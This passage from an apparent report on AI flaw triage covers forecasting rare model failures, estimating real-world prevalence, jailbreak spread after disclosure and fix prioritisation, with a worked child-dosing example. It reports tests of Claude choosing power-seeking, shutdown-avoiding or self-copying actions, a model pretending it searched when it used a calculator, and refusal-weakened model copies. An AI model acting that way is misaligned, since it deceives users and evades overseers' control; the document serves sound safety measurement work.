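2. Take the ten highest, and estimate what share of queries reaches each one. The top score among 1,000 queries stands for roughly one query in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
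5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel type because the error of language models falls along a similar curve during training. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

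### Three measures of risk

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each query gets one answer. It is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

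These risk measures can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near 50%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the best prompt and keep using it. Parents usually ask once and act on the answer, so aggregate risk matters more for the dosing team.

### How accurate the forecasts were

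Jones and colleagues tested misuse with questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

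The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten on average.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
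| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line clearly beats the baseline, but an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. More test data helped. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were also too low less often than the baseline's (34% of the time compared with 72%), which matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers a false sense of security.

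The tiny errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because a model choosing between two options often gives the bad one a substantial probability, and a forecast can't be wrong by a large factor when the true value is close to 100%. In the cases that matter most, where no test instructions had pushed the probability above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

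Most of the misuse results were based on the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method's average error in predicting worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment query would be riskier than the worst test query. When the true worst-query risk rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

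The forecasts covered simulated deployments with up to about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues could check them only because each simulated deployment was small enough to measure in full. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 test queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the method over that range.

### Estimating the risk of one query

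Sampling answers is the most realistic way to measure elicitation probability, but for rare failures it takes too many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by applying importance sampling to the answers rather than the queries. They make an unsafe copy of the model, sample answers from that, and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is an answer from the unsafe copy, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The original model writes that exact answer with probability p(x), and the unsafe copy writes it with probability q(x).

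Suppose the unsafe copy gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 500 gives 0.002%, the original's actual rate. Sampling directly from the original would require about 150,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

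The copy must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, most weights are close to zero and a few large ones determine the result. Angell and colleagues make the copy by weakening the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is closely tied to refusing. They can also blend the two models' probabilities, or let the copy write only the first few tokens and the original the rest. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that should give the least noisy estimates.

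Angell and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These percentages depend heavily on the judge that labels answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of the requests that the model always answered safely would be counted as having a harmful answer.

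Importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues report some much smaller probabilities, including one of about five in a trillion, but the brute-force check used only 10,000 samples per request and couldn't confirm anything that small.

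### The forecast on 7,725 paraphrases

A precise estimate of how likely one query is to produce a harmful answer may not hold for a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, that probability was about one in 8 million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for the worst paraphrase.

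They then randomly chose 30% of the paraphrases as test queries and used them to forecast the other 70%. The chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

where F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold. If 1% of test queries are above it, for instance, the chance that at least one of 300 new queries will be is 95%. The forecasts agreed well with the results on the remaining paraphrases.

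This was a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and the random split put paraphrases of almost every request in both sets. The result therefore shows that a sample of wordings predicts other wordings of the same requests, but it provides little evidence about new requests.

Angell and colleagues also took F directly from the test results, without fitting a line. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the forecast is zero for any threshold above the highest test result. A team that needs forecasts above that point could measure each query with Angell and colleagues' method, then fit the line from Jones and colleagues to the results.

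### The assumptions behind extrapolation

All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generator. In practice, a team can't check it just by comparing typical queries, because two sets can look almost identical on average and still differ greatly in their rarest queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proves that this can happen however small the difference between the two sets is by two common measures.

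The test sample must also include the kinds of questions that cause the rare failures. Suppose one parent in 100,000 pastes in a hospital letter that mixes pounds and kilograms, and these letters often lead to an answer of 1,500 milligrams. A test of 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including such a letter. If it doesn't, the line fitted to the ten points describes only the other parents' questions, and a better fit won't help.

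Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts based on 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

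Forty-four prompts is a small sample, less than half the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. Picking each model's worst size also makes the results look worse. Forecasts can also err in the opposite direction. On a similar measure of offensive replies from one of these models, forecasts for ten times the number of test prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that random noise tends to push the forecast up, a missing type of query pushes it down, and a curved tail can do either. They propose training the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which may help a developer before release but not a triager with a report to assess.

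The forecast also holds only while the system stays the same. New weights, a new filter or a changed system prompt can alter every elicitation probability, so the team has to measure those probabilities again after any such change.

Finally, the forecasts assume that users don't adapt. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after a refusal is no longer drawing at random from the test distribution. Even repeating the same prompts can produce results that the average failure rate doesn't predict. Suppose 100 prompts cause the model to fail 1% of the time on average, and an attacker tries each one 100 times. If every prompt has a 1% failure rate, the attacker will succeed with about 63 of them. If one prompt always causes a failure and the others never do, the attacker will succeed with only that one.

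Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate how failure rates vary between prompts and use more of the test runs on prompts that have rarely or never failed. Their method predicted the results of many attempts better than fitting a straight line to the results of a few attempts and extending it. It still assumes that each prompt's failure rate stays the same from one attempt to the next.

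Agents also complicate forecasting because a failed attempt may leave some progress in place. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that how quickly the risk grows with more attempts depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, each with a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance of finishing within 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. If the agent keeps each completed step, the chance is 99.7%. A test in which the agent never finished the task might look the same in both cases.

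### When the slope is slightly wrong

Suppose the dosing team draws 1,000 phrasings from its logs and measures the probability of "1500" for each. One phrasing in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. If the tail is straight, its slope is −8, and the size of the exponent falls by a quarter each time the number of phrasings grows tenfold, from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The worst phrasing in a million would therefore have a probability of 10^−1.27, or 5.4%.

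The table keeps the one-in-1,000 point fixed and changes only the slope. The last column assumes a developer with 24 million relevant questions a year, a hundred times as many as in the worked example.

| Fitted slope | Worst phrasing in a million | Share of questions with a probability above 10% | Such questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 13% | 1 in 470,000 | 51 |
| −7.2 | 7.1% | 1 in 2.7 million | 8.8 |
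| −8.0 | 5.4% | 1 in 6.6 million | 3.7 |
| −8.8 | 4.3% | 1 in 16 million | 1.5 |
| −10.4 | 2.9% | 1 in 92 million | 0.26 |

A 10% error in the slope hardly changes the forecast for the worst phrasing, but it more than doubles or halves the predicted number of dangerous questions. With only ten points, a 30% error is common even if the true tail is straight. The forecast could then be anywhere from 51 dangerous questions a year to one every four years.

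Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their baseline, where moderate errors in the highest probabilities produced very large errors in behaviour frequency. For misuse, averaging the line's forecasts over many random test sets roughly halved the error. A triage team with only one test set can at least refit the line to random resamples of that set's queries and report the range of forecasts.

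### When triage can use these methods

Forecasting is worth the effort when the harm would be severe, the expected number of uses is far larger than any test, and the tests have found few failures or none. The 330-milligram error doesn't need a forecast, because at a rate of 0.4% the team can count it in tests. The 1,500-milligram error might need one, and the team would then require at least several hundred phrasings drawn from real use, an automatic way to recognise the failure, and access to the model's token probabilities. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues do it also requires the model's weights, so outside researchers can use it only on open models.

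Three transcripts are too few to fit a line. If they all came from the same prompt, the team has only one query to measure, which gives one point, and any number of lines pass through one point. That point is also unrepresentative, because the reporter sent it in because it failed. Three different prompts would still be too few, since the fit needs the ten highest scores from a sample of at least 100.

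The team can still measure the reported query's failure rate on its own, which is most useful after an attempted fix. If 2,000 new runs produce no wrong doses, the rate could be one in 2,000 or one in a billion. Importance sampling, or reading the probability the model assigns to the wrong number, may distinguish these rates in a few hundred runs.

Deliberately producing a failure is harmless when the failure is a wrong number in a test, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that it may be dangerous when the failure is severe. This favours extrapolation for an agent that could do real damage during the test.

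None of these forecasts covers a failure that nobody has thought to define. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes tracking the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure, and using that chance to decide when a system is safe to release. This requires a rule for what counts as new. If the dosing team files 330 and 1,500 milligrams together as "wrong dose", the 1,500-milligram error will never count as a new type of failure, although it is far more dangerous to a child.

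## Estimating how often a flaw recurs in deployment

The 20,000 dosing questions a month in the earlier examples all came through the developer's own assistant, but exposure covers every product built on the model. If other companies' apps receive another 180,000 matching questions a month, the total is 200,000. At the 0.4% failure rate from the reruns, that produces 800 wrong answers a month. Given the interval around that rate, the number could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,580, even if the other apps fail exactly as often as the assistant.

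Most wrong answers do not lead to an overdose. The earlier chain of harm was based on the assumption that 20% of parents give the dose, but a search for matching questions also returns questions from nursing students and people who are only curious. If people act on 5% of the wrong answers, 40 children a month get an overdose.

The 5% is a guess. If the true share could be anywhere from half to double that, the two uncertainties together give a range of roughly 13 to 100 overdoses. Even unlimited testing could only narrow the range to 20 to 80, because the team would still not know what people do with the answers.

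Outsiders can measure some of these numbers about as well as the developer, but not exposure.

| Number | What the developer can know | What an outsider can know |
|---|---|---|
| Matching questions a month | A count from its own logs, but often not from its customers' apps | A rough guess from public user figures and public chat samples |
| Failure rate | Reruns with questions from real users | Reruns with invented or public questions |
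| Share of answers acted on | A survey of users | A survey, or calls to poison centres |

Suppose an outsider searches 100,000 public conversations and finds four that ask about a child's dose and give the child's weight in pounds. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate implies 120,000 such questions a month. But with only four matches, the 95% interval runs from about 33,000 to 307,000. The estimate will also be wrong if the people in the public sample differ from the chatbot's users.

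### Measuring prevalence in real conversations

A developer could take a random sample of one conversation in 1,000 from all its products. The sample would contain about 200 of the 200,000 dosing questions, which is enough to estimate exposure to within about 14%. It would contain only 0.8 wrong answers on average, making it nearly useless for measuring the failure rate. For a failure this rare, the developer can estimate exposure from the logs and the failure rate from tests. The developer could also use a simple keyword filter to search every conversation for "pounds" and the name of a medicine, and check only the matches.

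Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer may search. In their work on ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and all API traffic. The same rules would exclude nine-tenths of the dosing questions, because that share comes through other companies' apps.

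Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, show how a company can measure a rare problem without having staff read private chats. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and the analysis had three main steps:

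1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations where the problem could hardly arise, such as coding help. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe".
3. A privacy tool called Clio grouped similar cases and wrote summaries of each group, so the researchers could see patterns without seeing any one person's conversation.

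Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives the severe rate as about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues point out that at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The sample has 1.5 million conversations, so sampling error is small, and the 95% interval around 0.076% is about 0.072% to 0.080%. Errors by the labelling models could matter more. The screening step kept almost 90% of conversations rated moderate or severe on any measure. If it missed one severe case in ten, the true rate would be about 0.084%, outside that interval.

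Mistakes in the ratings could instead inflate the count of severe cases. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a model can meet that standard while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model rated one moderate case in 20 as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the severe count.

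The estimate of 76,000 also depends on people using the larger chatbot as they use Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development. Under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use less for coding and more for personal advice would probably have a higher rate.

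Most of these cases are hazards rather than confirmed harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the advice may never tell the chatbot.

A one-week study cannot show a trend either. Anthropic keeps conversations for a limited time, so to cover a longer period the researchers used conversations that people had chosen to rate. In that sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude's users changed or only the mix of users who gave ratings did. A dosing team with similar retention rules could not count last year's wrong doses.

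### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The post doesn't give a user count, so the last column below uses the figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
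|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would count some people more than once, because some show more than one sign. The columns for users and messages also measure different things. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users covers only explicit ones.

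OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Its detection system can't catch a useful share of such rare conversations without some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), those errors would make up most of the 0.07% estimate.

The table measures exposure, counting people who may be in distress rather than those to whom ChatGPT gave a bad answer. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the answers that fell short of its standards by 65–80% in these areas, but it does not publish the rate in ordinary use before or after the update. A 65% cut would reduce a rate of 10% to 3.5%, and a rate of 1% to 0.35%, so the number of people who still get a bad answer could differ by a factor of ten depending on the starting rate. The post's test scores of 91–97% do not provide the missing rate, because OpenAI chose those test conversations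 for their difficulty.

### Replaying old conversations on a new model

A triage team can use logs to measure how often the current model fails, but it may also need to know whether the next version will bring a flaw back. Williams and colleagues estimate this with replays, in which the new model answers messages picked at random from recent conversations. A judge model labels the answers, and the share labelled as a given misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, they run the same judge on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

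The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, the replay was closer for 8. A triage team can therefore use last month's rate while the system stays the same and use the replay for a new release.

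The replay's largest error was the GPT-5.4 forecast for calculator hacking, which was about 20 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Without the differences between the test setup and the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, often more than they did between models. One week's count may therefore not represent the whole year. For example, questions about fever medicine probably peak in winter.

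Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Like any sample, a replay will usually miss very rare failures, but the dosing error is common enough to show up. Suppose the developer takes the 20,000 dosing questions its own assistant received in a month and replays them on the next version. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, the replay should produce about 80 wrong doses.

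### Why the number of reports misleads

Many teams have no such logs and count complaints instead. Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and researchers have measured how many cases those reports miss. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with an intensive search for cases. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

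Multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor is unreliable because under-reporting rates vary. If a regulator has ten reports, 82% under-reporting implies about 56 cases and 98% implies 500. Severity does not reliably predict the rate either. In some studies of general practice, 80% of serious drug reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In some hospital studies, 95% of the serious reactions still went unreported.

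AI developers have less evidence to work with than drug regulators. In France the law requires health professionals to report adverse reactions, while a parent has no duty to report a chatbot and may not know where to report one. Pressing a feedback button takes a second, but many people will not press it because they have not noticed anything wrong. Anthropic found that people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations favourably.

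*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* advises researchers not to calculate how common a reaction is from voluntary reports, with exceptions such as when they have good data on how many people take the drug. The equivalent for an AI system is data on how much people use it. Even with good usage data, a team would still need to know what share of failures people report to estimate how often a flaw recurs.

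Duplicate reports inflate the count. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for duplicates in the World Health Organization's database of 44 million reports. Duplicates can arise when two people report the same case, one person reports it to two organisations, or staff fail to link a follow-up to the original. The software compares details such as age, sex, dates and drugs, and gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than on a common one. For medicines, it found 40% to 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set, and only 54% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates.

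AI flaw reports are also likely to include duplicates because, as Longpre and colleagues found, people who want to warn several organisations have to fill in a separate form for each. Two reports of "33 pounds, 330 milligrams" could come from two families or from one parent who wrote twice, and a session identifier would show which.

Engineers also call reports duplicates when they describe the same flaw, even if the events were separate. If 50 parents report the dosing error, a bug tracker may merge their reports into one entry. That is sensible for planning the repair, but the entry should keep a count of separate events, or the team loses its evidence of prevalence.

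Publicity can make reports jump even when the product has not changed. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national centre received 6 reports of side effects a month before any media coverage, and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Some patients may really have felt worse because they expected to. France had a larger surge in 2017, after a widely publicised change to the inactive ingredients of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of the national total for all drugs, and most concerned the new formula.

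A television story about the dosing flaw would lead curious viewers to try the question themselves, adding wrong answers that nobody acts on, but the assistant would not fail more often per question. The team can date each conversation to separate these wrong answers from older ones that are only now being reported. If most of the new reports concern conversations from before the broadcast, the flaw has not become more common.

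### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers use the same method on incomplete lists of cases. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear on both, the usual estimate of the total, with a correction for small numbers, is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

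*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier et al., 2021) applied it to patients in a French hospital with kidney damage caused by their medicines. Experts reviewing hospital records found 460 cases and staff had reported 67, with 59 cases on both lists. The formula gives 461 × 68 / 60 − 1, or about 521 cases, so staff had reported about 13%. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (Rey, Gras et al., 2022) did the same at another French hospital and found that staff had reported 6%. The reporting rate differed by about a factor of two, even for the same kind of injury in the same country. At the second hospital, 53% of the reported cases were in the most severe grade, compared with 18% of the unreported ones.

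Suppose that in one month 60 parents report a wrong dose to the dosing team with the app's feedback button, 40 report by email, and 10 of these parents use both. The estimate is 61 × 41 / 11 − 1, or about 226 wrong doses, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 330. This is far below the 800 that the team got by multiplying exposure by the failure rate.

The likely reason is that the method assumes independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose only 240 of the 800 people noticed that the dose was wrong. If each of them had a one in four chance of pressing the button and a separate one in six chance of writing, the team would expect 60 people to press the button, 40 to write and 10 to do both. The method would have counted approximately the number of people who noticed, but missed the other 560, including the parents most likely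 to give the dose.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, and too high when they are less likely. Either could happen with complaints, since an angry parent may use every channel and a busy one may only press the button. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* adds that researchers cannot test the independence assumption directly. A third list helps them check for dependence.

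Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the team recognises only seven of the ten parents who used both channels, its estimate rises from 226 to about 312.

Pairing sources that are largely independent works better. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two official sources of death records because they depended heavily on each other, then compared the result with church records. The dosing team could merge the button and email reports into one list of 90 people and compare it with a random sample of its logs. Suppose it checks a tenth of all matching conversations and finds 80 wrong doses, nine of which people had reported. The sample alone implies 800 wrong doses. The overlap shows that people report about 11% of them, which helps the team interpret the number of complaints in later months.

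### After disclosure and after a fix

All these methods measure past prevalence, and disclosure can change it, especially for a jailbreak, which other people can then copy and adapt.

According to Resilient Cyber, the US agency CAISI confirmed the 99% figure for the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Claude Fable 5 dispute. But the figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, which attackers can reword. Resilient Cyber also describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not show how hard the next successful prompt is to find, which matters more for prevalence than whether one exists.

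Suppose attackers use a secret jailbreak 1,000 times a month and it always works. Someone then publishes it, attempts rise to 50,000 a month, and the developer releases a fix. Of those attempts, 45,000 use the published wording, and the fix stops 99% of them, so 450 succeed. The other 5,000 use new wordings, and the fix stops only 60% of them, so another 2,000 succeed. The jailbreak now succeeds 2,450 times a month, more than twice as often as when it was secret, even though the fix stops about 95% of attempts.

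A flaw can persist after a fix even without attackers. Suppose the dosing team releases a corrected model that gets only one question in 10,000 wrong, but apps that account for 60,000 of the 200,000 monthly questions stay on the old version. The old version still produces 240 wrong doses a month, and the new one produces 14. The total has fallen by only about two-thirds, even though the fix is almost perfect. A fix that the team tested only on "pounds" and "lb" may also miss weights written like "2 stone 5".

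A flaw can persist or reappear in later versions. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 and still happened 35 times per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.4. The dosing team should keep the reported prompts and a varied set of similar ones, and test every new version on them.

A lack of reports after a fix is reassuring only if the team would otherwise have received some. If 90 people a month were reporting wrong doses before the fix, a week without a report would be strong evidence that it works. If the only reports come from families whose child falls ill, and these arrived about once every five months before the fix, the team would need about 15 months without a report to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

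### What an AI version of EPSS would need

In software security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit each publicly catalogued vulnerability in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says the model uses more than 1,400 features of each vulnerability and data from companies and groups that watch for attacks. It reports that version 3 lets a company cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work needed when ranking flaws by CVSS severity scores.

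EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Users have to estimate severity themselves, because EPSS does not cover how much damage an attack would do to a particular company, and a flaw with a high probability may be on a machine that hardly matters.

An AI equivalent would first need a shared catalogue. Software vulnerabilities have public identification numbers, but Longpre and colleagues found that the systems for reporting AI flaws use incompatible categories and rarely exchange reports. The catalogue would also need a rule for when a reworded jailbreak counts as a new flaw. If every wording got its own entry, most entries would never recur, and the predictions would look accurate without capturing how often the underlying method recurs.

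The harder requirement is a record of how often each flaw was exploited after it was found. Security companies can watch for attacks across many customers' networks, but attempts to jailbreak a hosted model appear mainly in the developer's private logs. At a minimum, developers would have to share monthly counts of attempts and successes for each flaw. With enough past cases, researchers could test statistically whether publication, the number of models affected or the skill required predicts how fast a jailbreak spreads.

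The system should also predict how many times a flaw will occur rather than whether it will occur. At 200,000 questions a month and a 0.4% failure rate, the dosing error is practically certain to happen at least once in the next 30 days. That would still be true if the error were 40 times rarer, because the team would expect 20 wrong doses. A forecast such as "350 to 1,580 wrong doses next month" distinguishes the two cases, and the developer can check it against the logs at the end of the month. Williams and colleagues did this kind of checking for GPT-5.4, finalizing their forecasts before they looked at the real rates.

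## Deciding which flaws to fix first

If 40 children a month get an overdose and one in 100 needs hospital care, the dosing flaw causes 0.4 serious injuries a month. Suppose two other flaws are waiting for the same engineers. One is a jailbreak that could help someone carry out an attack. The team guesses that each month it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an event with 10,000 serious injuries, or one expected serious injury a month. The other is a bug that loses messages and mildly annoys 100,000 people a month, who have to retype them.

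### Three flaws under five rules

| Rule | Dosing flaw | Jailbreak | Lost messages | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected serious injuries a month | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | Jailbreak |
| Worst plausible harm in one event | One child dies | 10,000 serious injuries | Annoyance | Jailbreak |
| People affected a month, on average | 40 | 1 | 100,000 | Lost messages |
| Risk matrix | Medium | Medium | Medium | No answer |
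| Risk priority number | 280 | 90 | 40 | Dosing flaw |

The jailbreak ranks above the dosing flaw on expected harm only because its monthly chance was guessed to be 1 in 10,000. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm falls to 0.1 and the dosing flaw ranks higher. The two are equal at 1 in 25,000. The team can't learn from experience whether the true chance is above or below 1 in 25,000. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 months without an event, or 2,500 years, just to put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the monthly chance. The dosing figure is also uncertain, since the earlier range of 13 to 100 overdoses implies 0.13 to 1.0 serious injuries, but a survey of parents could narrow it.

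To compare flaws by expected harm, the team also has to decide how many annoyances equal one serious injury. If the number is below 100,000, the lost messages come first. Many people would refuse to equate any number of annoyances with an injury, and they can rank the annoyances separately.

Ranking flaws by their worst case removes the need to guess a probability, because the jailbreak ranks first whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. This helps when nobody can estimate the chance, but it also means that a flaw with any defensible path to catastrophe outranks one that is causing children to be overdosed now, however many children are affected.

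The risk priority number comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to look for weak points in a design. They rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. Here the team's ratings gave the dosing flaw 8 × 5 × 7 = 280, the jailbreak 10 × 1 × 9 = 90 and the lost messages 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. The detection rating is useful for errors such as 330 milligrams, which looks like a normal dose. But multiplying the ratings treats ordinal values as quantities, as AIVSS does. The product can also miss large changes in probability. If an occurrence rating of 1 covers every chance below 1 in 1,000, the tenfold cut that reverses the order under expected harm leaves the jailbreak's score at 90. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the number in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

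None of these rules accounts for how long each fix takes. Suppose the dosing fix takes half a day and the jailbreak fix takes ten days. If the engineers start with the jailbreak, the dosing flaw remains for ten more days and causes about 0.13 expected serious injuries. If they start with the dosing flaw, the jailbreak waits half a day, which adds about 0.02. The team should therefore fix the dosing flaw first, even if it fully trusts the 1 in 10,000 figure. In general, the best order ranks flaws by expected harm per month divided by the days needed to fix them, highest first.

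A developer can combine the rules by keeping a short list of catastrophic outcomes, assigning separate staff to any flaw that could plausibly cause one, and ranking everything else by expected harm per day of work. The overdoses and the jailbreak would then need the same staff only if the developer were very short of people.

### Cox's argument against risk matrices

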